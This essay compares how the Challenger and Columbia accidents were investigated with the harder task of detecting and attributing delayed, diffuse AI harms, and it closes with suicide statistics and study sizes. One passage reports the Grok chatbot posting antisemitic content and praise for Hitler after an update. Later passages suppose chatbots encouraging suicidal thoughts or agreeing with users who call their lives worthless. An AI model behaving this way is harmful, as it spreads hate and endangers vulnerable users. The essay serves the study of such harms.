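# Detecting and attributing delayed, diffuse AI harms compared with visible launch failures

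## Visible accidents and slow, scattered harms

Harms from a technology differ in how easily people can notice them and trace them to a cause. When a spacecraft breaks up on live television, viewers know at once that something has failed, and investigators can start looking for the fault the same day. A product that slightly raises the risk of an illness among millions of users may go unnoticed as a cause for years, and even then nobody may be able to tell which cases it caused. Several of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) are similarly slow and scattered, including shifts in political opinion after conversations with a chatbot, crimes that AI made easier to commit, and worsening mental health among some users.

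The two fatal accidents of NASA's Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft flown from 1981 to 2011, are a useful standard of comparison for AI harms. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, 16 days after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Each accident killed all seven people on board. The Challenger inquiry established the physical cause in a little over four months, and the Columbia inquiry took just under seven. Their methods are worth describing in detail because much of the evidence they relied on has no ready equivalent when the suspected cause is a chatbot.

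### How investigators proved the cause of the Challenger accident

At launch the Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and two solid-fuel rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank. Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site. Every joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep hot combustion gas from escaping.

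Nobody in Mission Control noticed a problem during the flight, and no alarm sounded in the cockpit. The evidence came afterwards, from film and from telemetry, the measurements radioed to the ground. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986) sets out both on a single timeline. Cameras recorded a puff of grey smoke near the lowest joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. Eight darker puffs followed within two seconds, at roughly the rate the vehicle was vibrating after its release from the pad, so the joint was probably leaking each time it flexed open. The two cameras with the best view were out of order, so analysts used other film to place the smoke between 270 and 310 degrees around the booster's circumference, on the side facing the tank.

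A small flame appeared at 58.788 seconds, at about 305 degrees. Roughly a second later, telemetry showed lower pressure in the right booster than in the left, consistent with a growing leak. At 64.66 seconds the flame changed shape and colour because hydrogen from the tank was mixing with it, and the tank's pressure readings confirmed the breach. The lower strut between booster and tank gave way at about 72 seconds. The booster swung into the tank, the hydrogen and oxygen burned almost explosively, and aerodynamic forces tore the orbiter apart.

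Film and telemetry could not exclude an earlier fault elsewhere, so the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident examined the other possible causes one at a time: the tank, the main engines, the orbiter, the satellites on board, the left booster and sabotage. Sometimes a single piece of hardware was enough to rule one out. The tank carried explosive charges so that a safety officer could destroy it in an emergency, and salvage crews recovered most of them intact. The main engines had burn damage, but it was the type that occurs when an engine runs out of hydrogen, so it was a result of the accident.

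The best physical evidence came from the seabed. Crews used a remotely controlled submarine to search water between 100 and 1,200 feet deep, and brought up pieces of the right booster from both sides of the suspect joint. A burned hole ran from about 291 to 318 degrees around the booster, with its centre near 307 degrees, almost exactly where the flame appeared on film.

Laboratory tests showed how cold could keep the joint from sealing. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest point on the failed joint was probably near 28. An O-ring at 75 degrees springs back into shape five times as readily as one at 30 degrees. On a small-scale rig with the same narrow gap as the failed joint, the rings did not seal at 25 degrees and sealed consistently only at 55. The attribution to the joint was firm, but the reasons the joint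 failed were less certain. The Commission concluded that its design was too sensitive to temperature, dimensions, reuse and several other factors, but did not determine how much each contributed. Putty inside the joint may have delayed the pressure that seats the rings, ice may have pushed one of them out of place, and the small rig could not fully reproduce a joint 12 feet across.

### How investigators proved the cause of the Columbia accident

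Columbia required more reconstruction because the damage was out of sight for the whole mission. The foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing 0.2 seconds later. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but the two best cameras were 17 and 26 miles away, and the images could not show whether the foam had broken anything. The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, a heat-resistant composite that kept the hot air of re-entry away from the aluminium structure behind. Most people at NASA thought it implausible that light foam could seriously damage such a panel. Investigators therefore had to prove both that the wing already had a hole in it when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere and that foam could make one.

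Part of the answer came from luck. Columbia was the first orbiter in space, and engineers had fitted it with extra sensors for its early flights and never removed them. Many were long past their service life. Of 181 sensors in the wings, 55 had failed or were giving doubtful readings before the last launch. The extra sensors' data went to an onboard recorder, not to the ground. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), searchers found the recorder near Hemphill, Texas, on March 19, in almost perfect condition.

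The recordings showed abnormal strain behind the front edge of the left wing 270 seconds after Columbia reached the upper atmosphere, nearly six minutes before controllers on the ground saw anything odd. The order in which the sensors failed was as useful as their readings. Their cables ran in five bundles along the wing's front spar. Every sensor on the upper four bundles failed between 487 and 497 seconds, while one on the lowest bundle lasted until 522. Since the sensors were in different places, heat must have destroyed the cables where they ran close together. The investigators used this evidence to work out where the spar had burned through and that the hole had then spread downward.

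Investigators independently traced the damage to the same location by studying the wreckage. More than 25,000 searchers recovered about 84,000 pieces, some 38 percent of the orbiter. The heat-shield tiles found farthest west, which had probably come off first, came from just behind panels 8 and 9 of the left wing. It was hard to distinguish damage that occurred before the break-up from damage that occurred after it, because every fragment had fallen through searing air. Chemical analysis of the slag on the panels helped. On most panels the molten metals were mixed, which is consistent with a wing that melted all at once. On panel 8 the bottom layer contained metal from the fittings directly behind it and no aluminium, so those fittings had melted first, while the rest of the wing was still intact.

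Five lines of analysis independently led the Columbia Accident Investigation Board to a breach near panel 8: aerodynamics, heating, the sensor timeline, the debris and the images. The Board still had to show that foam could cause such a breach. In July 2003, engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas used a nitrogen gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of the same foam at a panel 8 that had flown 26 missions on another orbiter, Atlantis. The foam hit at about the speed of the original strike and made a hole 16 by 17 inches across, the largest damage listed in the Board's *Findings*.

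Some questions stayed open here too. The exact size of the hole in Columbia's wing is unknown, and the Board wrote that the precise reasons why the foam came loose may never be known. NASA had also seen both problems on earlier flights, when foam hit orbiters and hot gas damaged O-rings. The Commission found that NASA and its contractor had come to treat the booster joint fault as an acceptable risk.

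### What made the proof possible

Skill and money had much to do with these results, but so did the circumstances of the accidents. Six of them matter most for the comparison with AI:

- Investigators knew when each vehicle failed, often to a fraction of a second, and could match film, telemetry and wreckage against one clock.
- There were few vehicles and few flights. Challenger was on the 25th Shuttle mission and Columbia on the 113th, so engineers could compare the readings from Columbia's last re-entry with those from its earlier ones.
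- The configuration was fixed. Drawings and photographs from before the flight showed where each cable ran, and a panel from Atlantis could stand in for the one that Columbia lost.
- Physical remains survived, including the two sides of Challenger's joint and the slag on Columbia's panel 8.
- The deaths had no rival explanation. Investigators had to choose among possible causes of the break-up, but nobody had to ask whether the astronauts would have died that day anyway.
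- The inquiries could obtain the records. NASA seemed to withhold information in the first days after the Challenger accident and began to release it at the Commission's suggestion. The Columbia board went through more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews.

### Delay, diffuseness and cause

A delayed harm appears well after the exposure that caused it. Lung cancer, for example, usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke. A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so no single event shows its size. A heat wave can kill hundreds of people in a city, but many of them are old or ill, their death certificates may list only heart disease, and no single death looks unusual.

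Delay and diffuseness are separate properties, though people often confuse them. Columbia's fatal damage took 16 days to have an effect, but it came from one strike on one wing and killed seven people. The delay hardly hindered the investigators, because film showed when the strike happened and they could check the few other things that might have damaged the wing in orbit, such as space debris. Delay hinders an inquiry most when other possible causes accumulate in the meantime. Deaths in a heat wave, by contrast, follow within days but are scattered across a city, and that kind of diffuseness can stop an inquiry from starting.

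Detection means establishing that a harm is occurring or has become more frequent. Attribution means establishing how much of the harm, or which cases of it, a given cause produced. A hospital that notices twice as many poisonings as last month has detected an increase. If its doctors then trace half the cases to one brand of pills, they have attributed those cases. The Shuttle inquiries did not need to detect the accidents, because millions of people already knew about them.

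Attribution involves two questions: whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm and raises its rate in a population (general causation), and whether it caused the harm in a particular case (specific causation). Smoking causes lung cancer, but a doctor may be unable to tell whether it caused the cancer of a particular smoker who also worked with asbestos. The Columbia investigators needed to answer both questions. They used a gas gun to show that foam can break a wing panel, and film, sensor data and debris to show that it had done so on that flight. Before the gas gun test, doubt that foam could break a panel was a serious obstacle to accepting that it had.

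A claim about cause also depends on the counterfactual, the base rate and exposure. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the exposure. It is easy to state for Columbia, whose crew would almost certainly have landed without the foam strike. But if a voter changes her mind after talking to a chatbot, watching a debate and arguing with her brother, nobody can observe what she would have thought without the chatbot. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs without the suspected cause, such as the rate of lung cancer among people who have never smoked. Exposure is contact with the suspected cause, and it is the denominator of any rate of harm. For AI, researchers can count it in users, conversations or hours. Ten injuries would alarm most regulators if a product had a thousand users, but might be no more than the base rate if it had a hundred million.

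### Three harms from AI

Of the three harms, persuasion least resembles a Shuttle accident, and it is the one that could grow large without anybody detecting it. Chatbots may change people's beliefs or votes, either because someone has set them up to do so or as a side effect of ordinary use. A change of mind has no recorded time and leaves no physical evidence, and unless someone asked for the person's opinion beforehand, there may be nothing to compare the new opinion with. News, advertising, friends and events could also explain the change. An election has a date and a result, but the count doesn't show why people voted as they did.

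Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with AI, compared with the other tools they would have used. The harm may be obvious. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital has a time, a victim and often digital traces that investigators can examine, but they usually lack evidence of the AI's part in it. Attackers have good reason to hide their methods, and someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no log with any company. Even a complete transcript would not prove uplift, because the attacker might have managed just as well with a search engine, a manual or a hired accomplice. Misuse can also cause diffuse harm, as when AI makes thousands of small frauds slightly more convincing.

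Mental health effects fall between visible accidents and slow, scattered harms. A suicide or a psychotic episode is a definite event, often with a date, and the person's conversations with a chatbot may survive, so a single case can be investigated somewhat like a small accident. But other explanations are hard to rule out, because depression, psychosis and suicide all have a base rate and usually several causes. People who are already unwell may also turn to chatbots more often, so if heavy use is linked to illness, either could be causing the other. Milder effects, such as growing loneliness or dependence, may build up over months without any event that would prompt an inquiry.

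Some conditions are missing in all three. There are far too many users for anyone to examine each case as closely as a Shuttle flight. The configuration is not fixed, since a company can change a chatbot's model or instructions overnight, and the same chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question. Many of the most useful records are conversation logs on company servers, which outsiders can read only with the company's consent, the user's help or a legal order.

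If a company has kept the old version of a model and the transcript of a conversation, investigators can run the model on the same words as often as they like, whereas each wing panel from Atlantis could take only one test shot. Repeated runs would help establish how the chatbot tends to behave, but they wouldn't show how the person using it would have fared without it.

AI systems also fail in immediately visible ways, so the contrast is between kinds of harm, not between spaceflight and AI. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was removing the posts and crediting X's users with helping it find the problem quickly. By the end of the week, xAI had apologised. Engadget's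 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the company blamed an update with "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. The update had been live for 16 hours, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*.

Several conditions from the Shuttle inquiries also held here. The posts were public and timestamped, and a recent change to the system was an obvious place to look. But the explanation is xAI's own, so it carries less weight than a finding by an independent board with access to the code. It also covers only the chatbot's behaviour. If the posts made some readers more hostile to Jews, that harm was diffuse, and knowing which code was at fault doesn't help measure it.

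## The Shuttle warnings that were seen and misread

The Shuttle accidents were sudden, but foam had struck orbiters since the first flight in 1981, and hot gas had damaged O-rings for years before it destroyed Challenger. Until the accidents, the damage was mostly small, scattered over many flights and followed by safe landings, so it partly resembled a slow, diffuse harm. NASA noticed most of the damage but misjudged what it meant.

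### How foam became a maintenance problem

The foam was meant to keep ice from forming on the external tank, which held liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's original specification allowed no debris to come off the tank's critical zone during launch, apart from a little material worn away by heat. Designers relied on that rule when they built the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table.

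Columbia's first flight broke the rule against shedding debris, and so many tiles were damaged that workers had to replace more than 300. Engineers admitted that they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which images exist. On average, an orbiter returned with 143 dents in its tiles.

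Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand over one of the forward fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter. The first known loss there was in June 1983, when a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches broke away. NASA declared it an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that a specific part of the organisation had to fix the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam.

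NASA went on declaring anomalies, but its reasons for closing them grew weaker. In 1990 it first called foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 a 26-by-10-inch piece of foam came off the ramp, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history. Two NASA offices closed that case inconsistently, one as an accepted risk and the other as no safety issue. The following year, managers described foam losses as "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had seen before and believed it understood. After a flight in 1997 came back with 308 hits, NASA tried out changes to the foam over nine missions and then declared the shedding acceptable. According to the Board, the changes had only brought the shedding back to its earlier level.

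The last warning before Columbia came on October 7, 2002, during STS-112, a flight of Atlantis. A block of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the left bipod ramp 33 seconds after launch. It hit the ring that attached one booster to the tank and gouged the ring's insulation three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as every earlier loss detected at the ramp had been. A panel chaired by the Shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank's project office an "action", with a report due on December 5. The next Shuttle, STS-113, was to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight, so NASA planned two launches before it expected an explanation.

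At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank's project manager argued that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced people had made it, and that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. He added that the probability of another foam loss was no higher or lower than before, though an unchanged probability could still be too high. But the design had changed, and the Board considered his other points very weak.

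Schedule pressure probably contributed. NASA had committed to launching a major section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. STS-113 also had to bring home a Station crew who were nearing their limit of 180 days in orbit. An unresolved anomaly could have delayed both the launch and the crew's return.

### Counting the flights without damage

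NASA's headquarters safety office told the same review that there was a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off that area again. The calculation covered 61 flights and included only one loss, on STS-112. It also treated the right-hand ramp as equally likely to lose foam, although nobody had ever seen it do so. One loss among 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which is probably where the 99 percent came from.

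The Board arrived at a very different figure, about 10 percent. At its request, NASA searched its old images and found two losses from the left ramp that everyone had missed, in 1992 and 1994. That brought the total to seven, including Columbia's. Only 72 of the 113 missions had images good enough to show whether the ramp was intact, so the Board's rate was seven in 72. Dividing by all 113 would give 6 percent, but that assumes the ramp stayed intact on every mission without adequate images.

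The difference matters over many flights. If each flight has an independent 1 percent chance of losing the foam, the chance of at least one loss in ten flights is about one in ten. At 10 percent per flight, it is about two in three.

Uneven camera coverage can also create a false pattern. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia, and the Board first suspected that NASA had overlooked an obvious trend. But Columbia had been carrying a tank camera for longer than most orbiters. Images showed the ramp on 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30, and the Board concluded that the apparent trend was probably due to the cameras. Columbia's loss rate is still higher when only imaged flights are counted, at five in 26 compared with two in 47 for the other orbiters, but with so few losses the remaining difference may be chance.

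A similar gap in the evidence hid the effect of cold on Challenger's O-rings. In January 1985, a year before the accident, STS 51-C launched with its O-rings at 53 degrees, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary O-rings in both boosters, and heat also affected the backup ring in one joint. In February, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA that low temperature had made such leaks more likely, but still called the condition acceptable. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the presentation to senior officials reviewing the next flight later that month left out temperature.

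Thiokol then tested how well the rings sprang back when a joint opened. At 100 degrees a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The link with cold was less obvious in flight. The next four missions, launched between April and July, all had seal problems somewhere in the boosters, so anyone who looked only at damaged flights would find warm ones as well as cold ones.

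The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident illustrated the problem with two graphs. One plots temperature only for flights with "thermal distress", which means that an O-ring had eroded, let gas past or become too hot. These flights are spread across the temperature range, so the graph shows no clear link between cold and damage. The other graph adds the flights without damage, which cluster at the warm end. Including them shows that damage was usual in cold weather but rare in warm weather.

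Rates also helped show a second cause of O-ring damage. Before launch, technicians checked the joints for leaks by pumping in gas. NASA raised the test pressure for the joint at the booster's nozzle from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch in 1983, and the share of flights with O-ring problems in that joint rose from 12 to 56 percent. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 in 1985, 88 percent of flights had erosion or leaking gas. The test was blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas then came through the holes. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but accepted the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the rings would seal. A count of damaged rings would have been harder to interpret, because it would also have grown as NASA flew more often.

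Interpreting a warning requires knowing how many times the damage could have happened and been seen. That number was 72 flights for the foam, and for the O-rings it had to include the flights whose joints came back undamaged.

### Columbia's 16 days in orbit

On January 17, 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, the engineers reviewing the film were alarmed. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in its ascent, and they could not see the damage. One tracking camera had lost sight of the vehicle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, who led the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to obtain military images of the wing in orbit, the first of three such requests.

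The main contractor, United Space Alliance, classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside expected performance or previous experience. Under NASA's procedures, that label should have led to a "Tiger Team" with defined duties under the Shuttle managers. Instead, NASA and contractor engineers worked in a looser Debris Assessment Team, without clear direction from anyone running the mission. On Friday afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers were saying that the strike was not a safety concern and could wait until after the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend.

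Their estimates of the foam's size and speed proved very accurate. They estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply a projectile will penetrate a heat-shield tile.

In Crater, the depth of the hole grows with the projectile's length (raised to the power 0.45), diameter (0.55) and density (0.27). The formula takes the part of the speed directed straight at the tile, subtracts the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and raises the difference to the power two-thirds. The depth falls slowly as the tile gets stronger or denser, with the fourth root of its strength and the sixth root of its density. For a projectile of a given shape, the predicted depth is proportional to its diameter, so the formula gives an answer for a block of any size. But the constant that scales the result, 0.0195, came from experiments, and the answer is trustworthy only for projectiles like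 those tested.

The test projectiles had a volume of at most three cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was 400 times as large, by the Board's best estimate. NASA normally used Crater on launch day, to judge whether small pieces of ice on the tank were a threat, and had never used it during a mission. The Boeing engineer who ran it had done so only twice before, had reservations about using it for this strike, and did not consult the company's more experienced analysts in California.

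Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small projectiles and did not allow for the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. Neither reason was evidence of what a block 400 times as large as those projectiles would do.

For the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, the engineers used a similar formula, based on tests with small pieces of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that it would not get through even at that angle, because foam is less dense than ice. Both calculations had indicated danger, and the engineers overruled them on their own judgement. A formula used so far outside its tested range could not prove danger either, but its result was a good reason to get a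 picture.

The other two requests came on Tuesday, January 21. A United Space Alliance manager called Lambert Austin, the head of Shuttle systems integration, to ask what it would take to get images. The Debris Assessment Team also had its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mail his engineering managers to ask for outside help. Engineering managers were the wrong channel for a request during a mission, and Shuttle managers later described the request as an engineering wish rather than an operational need.

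By Wednesday morning, Hale and Austin had both contacted the Defense Department, and military staff had begun to look for ways to photograph Columbia. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it.

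In addition to the three requests, the Board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage:

- On January 19, Rocha asked a manager by e-mail whether anyone had requested an inspection by the crew. He never received an answer.
- On January 21, a manager mentioned that the crew had filmed the tank as it separated. Nobody asked the astronaut David Brown whether he had more film than the 35 seconds he had already sent down.
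- On the same day, NASA officials discussed a possible request with the government's imagery agency at an unrelated meeting, but did not follow it up.
- On January 22, Hale's call to the military started the search for suitable cameras that Ham then stopped.
- Also on January 22, Mike Card, a safety manager at NASA headquarters, raised the subject of images with a safety official in Houston. That official had heard that the strike was in-family, and took no action.
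- Card also spoke to NASA's most senior safety official, who left the decision to the Shuttle managers.
- On January 23, two Mission Control staff took Rocha's concern to a flight director. He checked with a colleague and declared it "a dead issue".
- On January 29, Card and the head of NASA's spaceflight office discussed an offer of military images. The office head was willing to accept it as a low priority, and no images followed.

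The managers had several reasons for not seeking images. Ham told her team on January 21 that the strike wasn't really a factor during the flight, because there was not much they could do about it. She was also due to help run the next launch, and wanted to know whether NASA's case for flying after STS-112 would stand up. She reread the case that day and e-mailed Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". Turning Columbia towards a camera would have interrupted the crew's experiments. Managers also expected poor pictures, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see. They trusted Calvin Schomburg, an expert on tiles but not on the carbon panels, who expected only a repair job.

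On January 24, the Debris Assessment Team presented its work to a crowded room. The engineers stressed the uncertainties but said their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, the manager who had heard them summarized the findings aloud for Ham's team without the engineers' charts, though he did mention "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the strike was only a turnaround issue, and he agreed. The official minutes of that meeting did not mention the strike.

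### How engineers came to have to prove danger

The rule for In-Flight Anomalies put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep flying, but during Columbia's last mission the burden shifted to those who were worried. The Debris Assessment Team learned that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need" for them. When investigators later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed images to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was serious before anyone would obtain them.

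The STS-113 review made this harder, because many of the same people had formally agreed one mission earlier that it was safe to fly with foam loss. Anyone who now called a strike dangerous was challenging that decision. The managers also accepted Schomburg's opinion before the analysis was finished, but expected the engineers to support their concern with numbers. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

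Much the same had happened the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a telephone conference against launching below 53 degrees. A NASA manager repeatedly challenged their case. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could say that cold made things worse but had no data to show by how much. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, voted without the engineers, and withdrew the objection. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, those who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

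The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that in both cases NASA asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. The cautious choice would have been much less disruptive for Columbia than for Challenger. Challenger's launch would have had to be delayed, while taking a picture of Columbia would have used some experiment time without committing NASA to anything.

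### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book on Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the longer process behind these decisions "normalization of deviance". People gradually accept a departure from requirements because earlier departures did no visible damage. This can happen without reckless people or secret rule-breaking, and NASA approved each step in its reviews.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used her idea to explain both accidents. When a part first behaves in a way the design does not allow, engineers analyse the damage, decide the vehicle can tolerate it, and let the next flight go ahead. If that flight lands safely, they treat the landing as evidence that the decision was right. When worse damage occurs, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original requirement. The Board likened NASA's "experience base" to an elastic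 waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

The O-ring case shows that a formal warning can have little effect. In June 1985, inspectors found that a primary O-ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed. Erosion had removed 0.171 inches of it, almost twice the maximum that engineers had calculated for a ring that seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, placed a "launch constraint" on the problem, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at each review to check that it was still within NASA's experience.

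Safe landings were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Foam came off the left bipod ramp on six known flights before Columbia's last one, and all six crews returned. If each foam loss had the same, independent 39 percent chance of destroying the orbiter, six safe landings in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time. The record therefore could not rule out a serious danger, even without accounting for differences in the size of the foam and where it hit.

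Boisjoly warned his company in writing in July 1985 that people could die if a joint failed, and the booster engineers left a record of growing concern about the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no comparable record for foam before Columbia's last flight. NASA had budgeted for tile repairs from the start, so people easily treated foam damage as part of a job they already considered routine.

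### Do the warnings look clear only in hindsight?

After an accident, it is clear which earlier problems mattered. Before the Columbia accident, a large loss of foam was usually followed by several flights without one, and engineers were dealing with other faults on every mission. NASA did act when a fault clearly threatened the vehicle, and sometimes stopped launches for months. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, and most people at NASA did not think that about foam. The same caution applies to any list of missed warnings compiled after a disaster, including warnings at AI companies.

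This objection is reasonable for the early foam strikes, but much weaker for 2002 and 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded that an independent review had criticised the Shuttle program in 1999 for using past success to justify more risk. During Columbia's flight, Ham asked whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" within hours, explaining that foam could cause damage that would lead to structural failure during re-entry, and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Engineers had also asked for images before anyone knew how the flight would end.

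NASA had made a similar check in December 1988, after debris hit Atlantis during launch. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the heat shield with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, later said the heat shield looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. One tile was missing, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to be behind it may have prevented a burn-through. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, but NASA later concluded that astronauts could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk.

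Whether an inspection would have saved the crew is less certain. At the Board's request, NASA worked out what it could have done if a spacewalk on the fifth day had revealed the hole. Ground crews working around the clock could have readied Atlantis for launch by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. By resting more and using less oxygen, Columbia's astronauts could have lasted until the morning of February 15, when their carbon dioxide filters would have run out. All seven would have crossed to Atlantis in spacesuits. The plan left almost no room for delay and would have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem. The Board called it challenging but feasible, and considered it much more promising than a repair in orbit with scraps of metal and a bag of ice.

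## Why statistics can miss a large harm or fail to assign it

NASA engineers could inspect the orbiter and boosters after each flight and count the dented tiles and scorched O-rings. Chatbots have far too many users to examine one by one, so researchers who suspect a diffuse harm usually have to compare totals or rates, such as the number of suicides in two years, and look for an excess. An excess of hundreds of deaths can still be too small to notice. Even a clear excess doesn't show which people would have been unharmed without the exposure.

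### A 1 percent rise in suicides

Suppose that chatbots raised the number of suicides in the United States by 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 48,824 suicides in 2024 and, provisionally, 48,789 in 2025 (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*). One percent is about 490 deaths a year, seventy times the number who died on Challenger.

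The annual count of suicides would vary by chance even if nothing about their causes changed. If deaths occur independently, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 220 here. An analyst who somehow knew exactly how many suicides to expect would probably notice 490 more. But analysts usually compare the count with the previous year's, which also varied by chance. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 310, and by convention it has to be about twice that to be statistically significant, so an extra 490 deaths would not be enough.

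Ordinary changes between years are larger still. The annual counts for 2005 to 2021 in CDC's *Provisional Suicide Data and Statistics 2022* (2023) changed by more than 490 every year, with changes ranging from 549 to 2,208 and averaging about 1,270. From 2005 to 2018, before today's chatbots existed, the number of suicides grew by 48 percent. Population growth explains part of this increase, but the rate also rose, from 10.9 to 14.2 per 100,000 people. If chatbots affected the number gradually, as more people began to use them, the effect would be easy to mistake for part of a similar trend.

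The count has been steadier since 2022, but it still varies enough to hide the hypothetical effect. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) lists 49,316 suicides for 2023, and the number fell by 492 in 2024. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, suggests in *Suicide Deaths* (2026) that a new national crisis line and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the recent decline. If chatbots had caused the hypothetical 490 deaths in 2024 and none in 2023, the fall would have been about twice as large without them, but nobody could have told this from the total.

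The suicide count is also uncertain. CDC's July 2026 figures showed 35 fewer suicides in 2025 than in 2024. By September, provisional data showed a rise of nearly 250, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). The revision was more than half the size of the effect in question. Some suicides may also be missing from the total because officials recorded them as accidental overdoses.

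The same 490 deaths would be obvious if they all occurred in one small group. In 2024, the suicide rate among the roughly 26 million US adolescents was 5.7 per 100,000, or about 1,500 deaths. Another 490 would raise that number by a third. So researchers have good reason to look separately at the groups that use chatbots most or seem most vulnerable, but they should choose the groups in advance. Anyone who tests 20 groups at the usual 5 percent level can expect one false alarm, on average, even if chatbots have no effect.

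### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

A chatbot might encourage one person's suicidal thoughts and persuade another to call a crisis line. A national suicide count can reflect only the difference between the deaths chatbots cause and the deaths they prevent. If chatbots caused 2,000 suicides a year and prevented 2,000, the count would be the same as if they had no effect.

Suicide totals can also hide opposite trends in different methods. The US total fell by about 650 between 2022 and 2024, but KFF found that firearm suicides rose to their highest level on record over the same period while suicides by other means fell. KFF could separate these trends because death certificates record the method of suicide, but the certificates have no entry for chatbot use.

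The net effect matters to someone deciding whether people would be better off without chatbots, but a company deciding what to fix needs to know the gross harm, because the harmful and helpful conversations may have different causes. If the 2,000 deaths came mostly from one behaviour, such as agreeing with users who say their lives are worthless, the company might be able to remove that behaviour and keep the benefit. Even a well-documented list of deaths linked to chatbots can't show the net effect, because it leaves out the people whose deaths chatbots prevented.

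### How many people a study needs

Instead of watching a national total, researchers can compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. The number of people they need depends mainly on how rare the outcome is and how much the exposure raises its rate. A standard formula for two groups of equal size is:

person-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ is the rate without the exposure and r₂ the rate with it. A person-year is one person followed for one year. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent if there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

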